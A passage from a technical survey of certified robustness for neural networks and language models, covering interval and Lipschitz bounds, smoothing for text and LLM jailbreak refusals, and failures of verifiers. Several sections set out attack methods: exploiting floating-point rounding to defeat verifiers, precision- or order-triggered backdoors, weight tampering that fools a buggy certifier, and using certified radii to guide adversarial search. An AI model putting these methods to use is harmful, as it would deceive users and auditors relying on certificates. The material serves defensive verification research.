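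Using boxes at every position also ignores the limit of $k$ replaced words. If each replacement can lower the margin by 0.2 and the effects add up, three replacements lower it by 0.6 and 20 lower it by 4. With a starting margin of 2.5, the decision is stable for $k = 3$, but the bound from boxes at all 20 positions is too loose to prove it. A verifier can instead compute a separate bound for each of the 1,140 sets of three positions, with boxes only at those positions. With 50 alternatives per word, these 1,140 bounds cover 143 million sentences that would otherwise have to be tested one by one.

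The remaining slack comes from the network. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes instead of boxes to verify language models against synonym substitution in toxicity detection and gender-bias checks. Each point in a zonotope is a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own factor between $-1$ and 1. The zonotope records which neurons depend on the same factor, so opposite effects can cancel, as in backward substitution.

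Long texts are difficult even for zonotopes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured how certified radii change with distance in a document for two kinds of network that read text step by step, the LSTM and the GRU. For the LSTM, the median radius at a distance of 1,024 was between 1% and 12% of the radius at a distance of 1, depending on the training run. For the GRU, it was less than 0.004%. The prediction had been at least 10% on most documents for both. These radii don't show how much of the decline comes from loose bounds and how much from real sensitivity.

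### Boxes around whole sentences

Another approach verifies only a small classifier and leaves the language model unverified. The language model turns a sentence into one vector, called an embedding, which the classifier takes as input. In the safeNLP benchmark, still in use in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the classifier must give the same answer everywhere in a box around the embeddings of a sentence and some rewordings.

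Almost none of that box corresponds to text. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, but it may be drawn from only a few dozen sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences. A verifier may therefore reject a box because of a counterexample that doesn't correspond to any text.

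A certified box can also contain a sentence that should get a different answer. Casadio and colleagues study, among other tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. They asked a language model to reword such a question, and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's embedding lies in the box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

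The opposite failure occurs when a real paraphrase lies outside the box, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Smaller regions are easier to verify but miss more paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes drawn around actual rewordings were easier to verify and covered more paraphrases than fixed-size regions around each sentence. Training the classifiers against attacks within those boxes made them even easier to verify.

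No size can fix both failures if the embedding puts paraphrases far away and changes of meaning nearby. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested this on 209 short questions, each with 25 paraphrases and 15 edits that changed the meaning, such as a negation or a different name. For 70% of the questions with one embedding model and 80% with another, at least one of these edits was at least as close to the original as the furthest paraphrase. Any ball around such a question that contains all its paraphrases therefore also contains a question with a different meaning. With paragraphs of about 110 tokens (words or parts of words), this happened in none of 64 cases with the first model and one with the second.

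### Lipschitz bounds that count edits

A Lipschitz certificate can work directly with the number of edits. If each edit lowers the margin $m(x)$ by at most $L$, the decision is stable for up to $k$ edits whenever $m(x) > kL$. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 2.5, the decision is certified for up to two edits.

The usual distances between vectors are a poor basis for $L$ because they compare texts position by position. Inserting one character at the start shifts all the others by one position, so the two texts then differ almost everywhere. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the ERP distance, a variant of the Levenshtein distance that compares sequences of vectors while allowing for such shifts.

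Convolutional networks suit this distance because each filter looks at only a few neighbouring characters. Suppose a filter gives every group of three consecutive characters a score between 0 and 1, and the network adds up the scores. Replacing a character affects at most three groups. Inserting one replaces two groups with three, and deleting one does the reverse. In each case the total changes by at most 3, so dividing the total by 3 gives a constant of 1.

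In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained convolutional classifiers this way, dividing each layer's output by the layer's Lipschitz constant. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. The method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. Its bounds are conservative for the same reasons as Lipschitz certificates for images. The method doesn't work for ordinary transformers because their attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

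### Voting on masked copies

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so smoothing methods for text hide or replace random words. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, keeps $s$ of the $n$ words in each copy and replaces the others with a mask symbol.

Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ words. If a copy hides all of them, it is identical before and after the attack. For randomly chosen positions, the probability of this is

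$$\rho = \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

Only the other copies can change their votes. In the worst case, the leading class loses a share of $1 - \rho$ and its rival gains the same share, so the decision is stable if

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho).$$

For a 20-word sentence, the leading class needs at least the following lead in vote share:

| Words kept | 1 word replaced | 2 words replaced | 3 words replaced |
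|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.79 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.96 |

Even a lead of 1, the largest possible, can't be certified if each copy shows at least half of the words. An altered word then appears in at least half of the copies, and a classifier that reacted to that word alone could overturn the vote.

The certificate applies to the vote, and it covers any replacement words, not just listed synonyms. It is conservative because it assumes that every copy with an altered word changes its vote. It doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because these shift all the words after them.

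Some classifiers judge text and images together, and separate certificates for the two can't simply be combined. Suppose a filter flags a post with 90% of the vote, and the noise on the image has standard deviation $\sigma$. With the text unchanged and a threshold of one half, the certified radius for the image is $1.28\sigma$. If an allowed change to the text can lower the vote to 60%, the radius falls to $0.25\sigma$. Delattre and colleagues therefore derived a certificate for the worst case when both text and image can change. They tested it on memes in which the picture and the text are harmless separately but harmful together. A baseline that kept random parts of the picture and the text certified none of these memes.

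### Certificates for large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can in principle certify commercial models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GPT-3.5. The method first shortens the input to its most important words. It then makes copies with random words replaced by synonyms, discards those whose meaning appears to have changed, and counts the model's answers on the rest.

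With 1,000 copies per input, the average certified radius was 3.51 words for news topics, 1.58 for the sentiment of film reviews and 1.16 for the final answers to school mathematics problems. RanMASK, with the same shortening step, reached 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80 words respectively.

These radii depend on assumptions that the method doesn't guarantee. The proof treats two copies as identical if they keep the same original words. But the method replaces the other words with synonyms, so an altered word can affect a copy even after it is replaced. The calculation also uses an estimate in place of a worst-case factor, which assumes that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy keeps an altered word. And the radius counts changes to the shortened sentence, while an attacker changes the full one and may influence which words remain after shortening.

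In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether Llama-3-8B refuses harmful requests. Their method hides random tokens of the user's text, the only part an attacker can change, and keeps the system's own instructions intact. They report that with 70% of the user's tokens visible, 73.5% of the refusals are certified against five token edits.

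That figure can't be right. The theorem requires a lead of more than $1 - 2\rho$, but its proof gives $2(1 - \rho)$, the condition derived above. If 70% of the tokens are visible, $\rho$ is 0.3 for a single edit and the required lead is 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the method can't certify even one edit. Keeping 30% of the tokens allows at most one edit and keeping 10% allows at most six, but the reported median radii for these settings are 21 and 28. Copies with so few tokens are also hard to understand. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 34.2% with 10% of the tokens and 68.3% with 90%.

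Cheng and colleagues also measured how often actual attacks succeeded, and one attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result doesn't depend on the theorem, but it covers only the attacks they ran.

#### Proofs for parts of a model

Methods that use the model's weights are still far from certifying large language models. Ladner and Althoff report that current verifiers can't handle all of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The bounds often become too loose as they pass through the layers.

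They instead verified single layers, to check how closely the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a model match the real one. For each layer, they built a set around the internal values produced by sampled rewordings. The bound holds on that set, but they have not proved that every allowed rewording stays inside it. To link the layers, the set of possible outputs from one block would have to fit inside the input box of the next. For the layer they examined most closely, the box was about five times too small.

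Some predictions can't be certified because they aren't robust. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's next-token prediction changed 21% of the time.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certifying 90% to 97% of outputs for BERT-tiny, a language model with about four million parameters. However, its standard settings use a sampled estimate of sensitivity multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. On a small test transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven bound. The safety factor covers very little of that difference, and as with CLEVER, the samples may have missed the worst case.

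#### A certified label is not a certified answer

Smoothing counts votes, so it works best when the possible answers are few or easy to compare, such as a topic, a refusal or a final number. A certificate for the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't cover the reasoning, and a certificate that a model will comply with a request doesn't limit what it writes.

A language model writes a free-form answer by choosing one token after another. If it always picks the most likely next token, its answer stays identical as long as each choice is stable given the tokens before it. The certified bound for the whole answer is then the smallest of the bounds for its tokens. If "big" and "large" are almost equally likely at some step, that bound can be close to zero, even though either word would do. A certificate that allows different wordings needs a test of whether two answers mean the same thing, and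 any errors in that test carry over to the guarantee. If a model chooses tokens at random, a certificate can only cover its distribution over answers.

### Pipelines and discrete gates

Many applications use a language model as one of several steps, such as searching for documents, writing an answer, checking it and taking an action. Koomullil proposes certificates for the steps around the model. Each step $i$ has a margin $m_i$, the size of change below which its guarantee holds, and a gain $g_i$, its Lipschitz constant for changes below the margin. A discrete gate, such as a rule that keeps a document if its score is above 0.7, has a gain of 0 because it returns the same result for every change below its margin.

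The gains multiply like the constants of a network's layers. If $\epsilon\, g_1 g_2 \cdots g_{i-1}$ is below the margin $m_i$ at every step, a change of size $\epsilon$ at the start doesn't alter the final output. The budget for the pipeline is

$$B = \min_i \frac{m_i}{g_1 g_2 \cdots g_{i-1}},$$

where the minimum leaves out all steps after the first gate with a gain of 0.

Koomullil illustrates this with seven steps and made-up values:

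| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.12 | 50 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |

The first step computes an embedding and passes on any change below 0.12 at its original size. The second step is a gate with a margin of 50, so a change that small can't flip it. All later steps then receive the same input as they would without the change, so the margin of 0.08 at step 4 doesn't matter and the budget is 0.12. If the gate's margin were 0.05, the budget would fall to 0.05. A change of 0.06 could then flip the gate, and later steps might work with entirely different documents.

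#### Testing the margins

The formula is correct if the margins are, but the embedding margin is doubtful. Koomullil sets it to the largest distance that any paraphrase on a fixed list moves the embedding, which doesn't show how much movement the later steps can tolerate. If the embedding model moved three times as far in response to paraphrases, the example's budget would triple, even though the pipeline would be less stable.

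In Koomullil's experiments, changes of this size often altered the retrieval results. For the short questions, 81% to 85% of the paraphrases changed which ten documents the search returned, depending on the embedding model. For the paragraphs, 63% to 73% did. Koomullil concludes that the bound is too loose to predict such changes.

The retrieval step needs its own margin. Koomullil proved that a document's similarity score changes by no more than the distance the embedding moves. The tenth document's score could fall by that much while the eleventh's rises by the same amount, so the top ten results are guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap between those two scores is more than twice the distance. A valid margin is therefore half the gap, which may be tiny. The margin must also use the same measure of distance as the previous step's output, or the two can't be compared.

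The list of paraphrases is another limit, because a paraphrase that isn't on it may move the embedding further. The proof is a smaller concern. Lean has checked it for two steps, and a short written argument extends it to any number of steps.

Gates can also give guarantees that need no bound on the model. In another of Koomullil's experiments, a language model proposed file operations, and a gate allowed only those that met conditions declared in advance, such as who owns the file. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe operations. The gate blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The gate blocked none of six permitted operations that deleted or altered files. The other six unsafe operations met every declared condition. Five were deletions within the allowed number, and one moved a recently changed file.

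## Certificates that were wrong or covered the wrong thing

A soundness proof usually assumes that the network is computed exactly and that the verifier has no errors. But both are programs, and rounding or a bug in either can produce a false certificate, meaning that an allowed input change can alter the certified decision. A correct certificate can also be of little use if the changes that occur in practice are outside the range it covers.

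### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Networks commonly run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes out as 0 in this format because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. Most verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN, assume that the network computes without rounding. If the worst-case margin is tiny, they can certify a decision that rounding changes when the network runs.

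Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such decisions on purpose. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an allowed input whose margin is close to the smallest possible, and therefore close to zero.
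3. Add random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to patches of that input, stay within the budget, and keep the changes that lower the margin as the real software computes it.

Rounding errors vary erratically from one input to the next, so some input changes push the computed margin below zero. Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same convolution. They found such a change in 82 of 320 cases, and every implementation failed at least eight times. A fast algorithm that rounds more heavily than the others failed most often, in 32 cases.

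Slack in the bounds gives some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, where MIPVerify had gone wrong. But an attacker who designs the network can remove that protection. Jia and Rinard built such a network with two logits. The first is a constant $10^{-7}$, and the second comes from a ReLU whose input, in exact arithmetic, is never positive on the perturbation set. CROWN proves that the second logit is always zero, so the first class wins. In floating point, rounding lifts the second logit above $10^{-7}$ at some allowed inputs, which changes the decision.

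Multiplying both logits by $10^7$ and clipping them to the range from $-2$ to 2 makes them look ordinary. Because a network can magnify rounding errors this way, certifying a budget of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999 isn't guaranteed to fix the problem.

### One network, several deployments

Rounding also depends on the order of additions, which can change with the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound if its bounds cover every output the deployed network might compute, and theoretically sound if they cover only the exact output.

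To show the difference, they built backdoors triggered by how the arithmetic is carried out. A hidden neuron computes a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the network behaves normally. One such network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it processed the images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

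Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers. All ten detected the easiest of three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, but missed the hardest of the three and the backdoor that depends on precision. The hardest order-dependent backdoor never triggered in the eight environments they tried, although some possible orders would trigger it. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier wouldn't help, because the network is harmless in exact arithmetic.

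If the deployed software always adds numbers in one known order, interval bounds computed with the same order and rounding rules are practically sound. But the verifier has to know those details, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough of them. Some researchers therefore verify a network's C code instead.

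### An audit of a published certifier

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, audited the program that Leino and colleagues published for training and certifying networks with small Lipschitz constants. They found two bugs, a rounding problem and a weakness in the method itself.

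The program's weakness is its use of power iteration to estimate each layer's Lipschitz constant. This method repeatedly multiplies a random vector $v$ by $M^\top M$, where $M$ is the layer's weight matrix, so that $v$ gradually turns towards the direction $M$ stretches most. The estimate is $\|Mv\| / \|v\|$. Since $M$ stretches no vector by more than the true constant, the estimate approaches that constant from below. Stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

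Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead. It replaces $M$ by $M^\top M$ several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then undoes the repeated squaring with further square roots. Its estimates approach the constant from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. The table compares Gram iteration with power iteration, started from $(1, 1)$, for a layer that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The true constant is 2.

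| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration started from $(0, 1)$, it would return 1 at every step. Small errors also multiply across layers. If the constants of ten layers are each 5% too low, the certified radius is 1.67 times what it should be.

The most striking failure came instead from a safeguard against division by zero. Power iteration rescales its vector after each step, and the program added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length before dividing by it. In a layer with very small weights, the length can be much less than $10^{-9}$, so the rescaling shrinks the vector and the estimate comes out too low, by about 6% for a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$.

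Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network that was 98.45% accurate. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the outputs essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for input changes of $\ell_2$ norm up to 1.58. Of the 10,000 decisions, attacks within that limit changed 8,682 that the program had certified. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

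Because of the second bug, the program ignored every class whose logit tied with the highest one when it looked for the strongest rival. If all the logits were equal, it found no rival and certified the decision for any budget, although the margin was zero. Tobler and colleagues could find such inputs for all three image classifiers they tested. The rounding problem also made the program certify every decision when the weights were extremely small, because the calculated Lipschitz constant was zero.

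These failures occur only with unusual weights or inputs, and they made little difference to normally trained networks. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about code, and proved that it never certifies an unstable decision of the exact network. On three networks trained with Leino and colleagues' method, the replacement's certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below the original program's.

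#### Rounding defeats the verified certifier too

The Dafny proof assumes the network doesn't round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked whether a Lipschitz bound has enough slack to cover rounding error. On the three normally trained networks, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual budgets. False certificates existed for other inputs, but only at budgets between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

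Murray then tampered with the MNIST network, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and correcting for it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost completely cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to one has no effect, and subtracting the million afterwards doesn't recover the 0.02.

The tampered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar tampering led to at least 204 false certificates (2.5% of the certified images) for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10.

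A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's solution keeps the constant and adds two terms for rounding. If $\ell_j(x)$ is the lead over class $j$, and $L_j$ limits how fast that lead can fall, the new certifier requires for every rival class that

$$\ell_j(x) \;>\; L_j\,\epsilon + E_{\text{original}} + E_{\text{ball}}.$$

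The first added term bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and the second bounds it at all other inputs within the budget. This check rejected every known false certificate. The table shows how much the check reduces certified accuracy, in percent, for 32-bit networks.

| Network | $\ell_2$ budget | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, partly measured |
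|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the results to replace some worst-case estimates. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs are large compared with the budget. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost less than one point. The method certifies no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

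### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

On most benchmarks, a false certificate is detected only if somebody finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The organisers later traced the perfect score to faulty use of an outside solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with planted counterexamples. For half of the inputs, they chose a random change within the budget and a random wrong class, then trained the network to assign that class to the altered input. They also trained it to resist attacks everywhere else.

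These aims conflict because the attacks search the neighbourhood that contains the planted input. A large lead for the wrong class makes the planted input easier for attacks to find, so the training loss doesn't reward a lead beyond a small fixed value. Training also reuses the attacks from several recent rounds, because learning to resist a new attack often undid the resistance to earlier ones. Finally, Zhou and colleagues discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find.

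The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in three of the best-known verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a verifier whose bounds are too loose to certify anything also passes. The benchmark also includes inputs without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every decision is unstable. In the version used in the 2025 competition, however, all the problems had counterexamples, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so any reported proof probably meant a bug.

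#### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the number of "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)" for each tool in the regular track, where CE stands for counterexample. The total is 1,135, of which 955 came from Agate, an early version of a tool still under development. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. The remaining four came from three tools, including one from the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN.

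These figures include both false certificates and cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. They can also miss some false certificates, because a false proof still earns full points if no tool refutes it with a valid counterexample.

Rounding can make even a counterexample doubtful. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. The tolerance effectively enlarged the perturbation set, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it.

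Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any proof from another tool. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, for example because the original class still leads by 0.00005, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against other tools. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so its verdicts are reproducible but may be mathematically wrong in borderline cases.

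### Checkable proofs and what they leave to trust

A verifier could also supply a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. For the two-neuron network, the proof can consist of the inequalities $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$ from the tightened relaxation. The checker confirms both and adds them up. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the inequalities, so a bug in the verifier can't make a correct checker accept a false proof. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole perturbation set. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods produce such proofs only for particular verifiers, which leaves most other tools untested.

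A valid proof may apply to a different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually work on an exported copy, and export can change details such as how a layer pads the edges of an image or which words an attention layer ignores. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, uses the same formal definition to run and train the network and to check certificates. It can also represent 32-bit rounding explicitly, but its proofs don't cover its fast routines for graphics processors.

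Some owners want to prove that a model is robust without revealing its weights. They can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result. Baluta and colleagues (2026), in *Azkaban*, point out that rounding can make earlier zero-knowledge certification protocols unsound. These protocols lose more precision than ordinary software because they approximate fractions with whole numbers from a finite set. Azkaban's interval arithmetic remains sound under this rounding, and Baluta and colleagues know of no earlier zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness.

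| Approach | What a computer checks | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier by Tobler and colleagues | The certifier's code, for a network without rounding | A few standard facts about matrices, and that rounding in the deployed network is harmless |
| Certifier by Murray | The theory, including rounding | The Python code, standard facts about matrix norms, and that the deployed software follows the usual rounding rules |
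| TorchLean | Certificates, against a formal definition of the network | Graphics-processor routines and other outside software |
| Azkaban | A calculation on secret weights | The cryptography, and that the service runs the same model |

Jia and Rinard suggest eliminating rounding errors. If all neuron outputs are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the computed sum is off by less than half of $s_0 s_1$, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. The extreme case is a network whose weights and internal values are all 1 or $-1$. Such networks can be hard to verify for other reasons, as the traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition were.

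### Certified changes and expected changes

A true certificate is useful in an application only if its perturbation set contains the input changes that will occur there. The competition includes benchmarks based on several applications, and they differ widely in how well they meet this condition. A proof about one of these benchmarks isn't evidence about a deployed product.

The properties checked on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks come closest to a real requirement. The networks' inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the ten properties cover stated ranges of these inputs. For example, the no-conflict proof for distant aircraft covers every situation in its range, not only small changes to one recorded encounter. But each proof concerns a single recommendation and doesn't show how an encounter develops as the pilot follows one after another. The competition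 also checks six of the ten properties on only one of the 45 networks.

Another benchmark, cersyve, does cover what happens over time. It has nine control tasks with two to six variables, and its properties cover every state within specified limits. The verifier has to show that the system remains in a safe set from one step to the next. The network includes a model of the system's physical behaviour, so the proof applies to a real machine only as far as that model is accurate.

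The budgets in the MetaRoom benchmark are much further from normal use. Its networks recognise indoor objects in images from a robot's camera, and the certificate has to hold while the camera moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues give example budgets of 0.00001 metres for distance and 0.00025 degrees for rotation. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves more than 3,000 times that distance between consecutive frames of video at 30 frames per second.

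Many small certificates can cover a larger range. Each covers movement in both directions, so 500 of them span one centimetre. If the camera may also turn through one degree, each of the 500 positions needs 2,000 ranges of rotation, which makes a million combinations. The benchmark treats the two motions separately, so its certificates don't cover such combinations.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark describes motion. It records each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, then allows every pixel to vary independently within its range, which includes many images that no camera movement could produce. Ordinary pixel budgets have the opposite problem, since they can exclude harmless changes. If a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel, some values change by 255 brightness steps, far outside a budget of 8.

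A benchmark on slanted handwriting represents slant with a generative model, a network that produces slanted versions of a digit. The certificate covers every version the model produces from a small region of its internal settings. This describes slant much more closely than a pixel budget does, but the guarantee doesn't cover slants that the model can't reproduce.

### Whether certificates make a model more secure

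The argument for using certificates in security is that they hold against future attacks as well as known ones. But they only cover input changes within a set bound, and attackers don't have to stay within it.

A certificate forces attackers to make larger changes, which a person or another program might notice, depending on the size of the budget. On CIFAR-10, a change just over the $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255 would be invisible if spread evenly across the image. Changes that exceed a larger budget are easier to notice, but certified accuracy is lower at larger budgets. A system that abstains on all uncertified inputs may turn away a large share of ordinary users, and an attacker can disrupt the service by pushing more inputs into the uncertified group.

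False certificates can also make a tampered model look trustworthy. Tobler and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a model online with a claim about its robustness. A user who runs the same faulty certifier gets the same reassuring result. Better certifiers can prevent this deception. Murray's method, for instance, certified nothing on the tampered networks at the usual budgets. But it can't prevent the deception if the deployed software uses different rounding rules from the proof.

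Even a true certificate can help an attacker search. Suppose the two-neuron network returns class A at the original input, $(0, 0)$, and the attacker wants the smallest $\ell_2$ change that makes it return class B. The attacker already knows that $(2, 0)$ gives class B. B leads by 1.5 at that point, and the lead can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius around $(2, 0)$ is 0.75.

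The attacker can therefore move almost 0.75 back towards the original and be certain that the answer is still B. This step ends almost exactly at $(1.25, 0)$, the closest point at which the decision can change. Bisection between the two inputs would take ten runs of the network to come within 0.002 of that point. In a larger network, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance, so the attacker would need several steps.

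This doesn't make the original certificate false, because the altered input lies outside its radius. Developers can use the same procedure to measure how much a certificate underestimates the true distance. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate Lipschitz radii, so publishing the radii mainly benefits attackers who can only send inputs and read the answers. An operator can withhold the radii from users without the weights and return only a decision or an abstention, although each abstention reveals that the radius is below the operator's budget.
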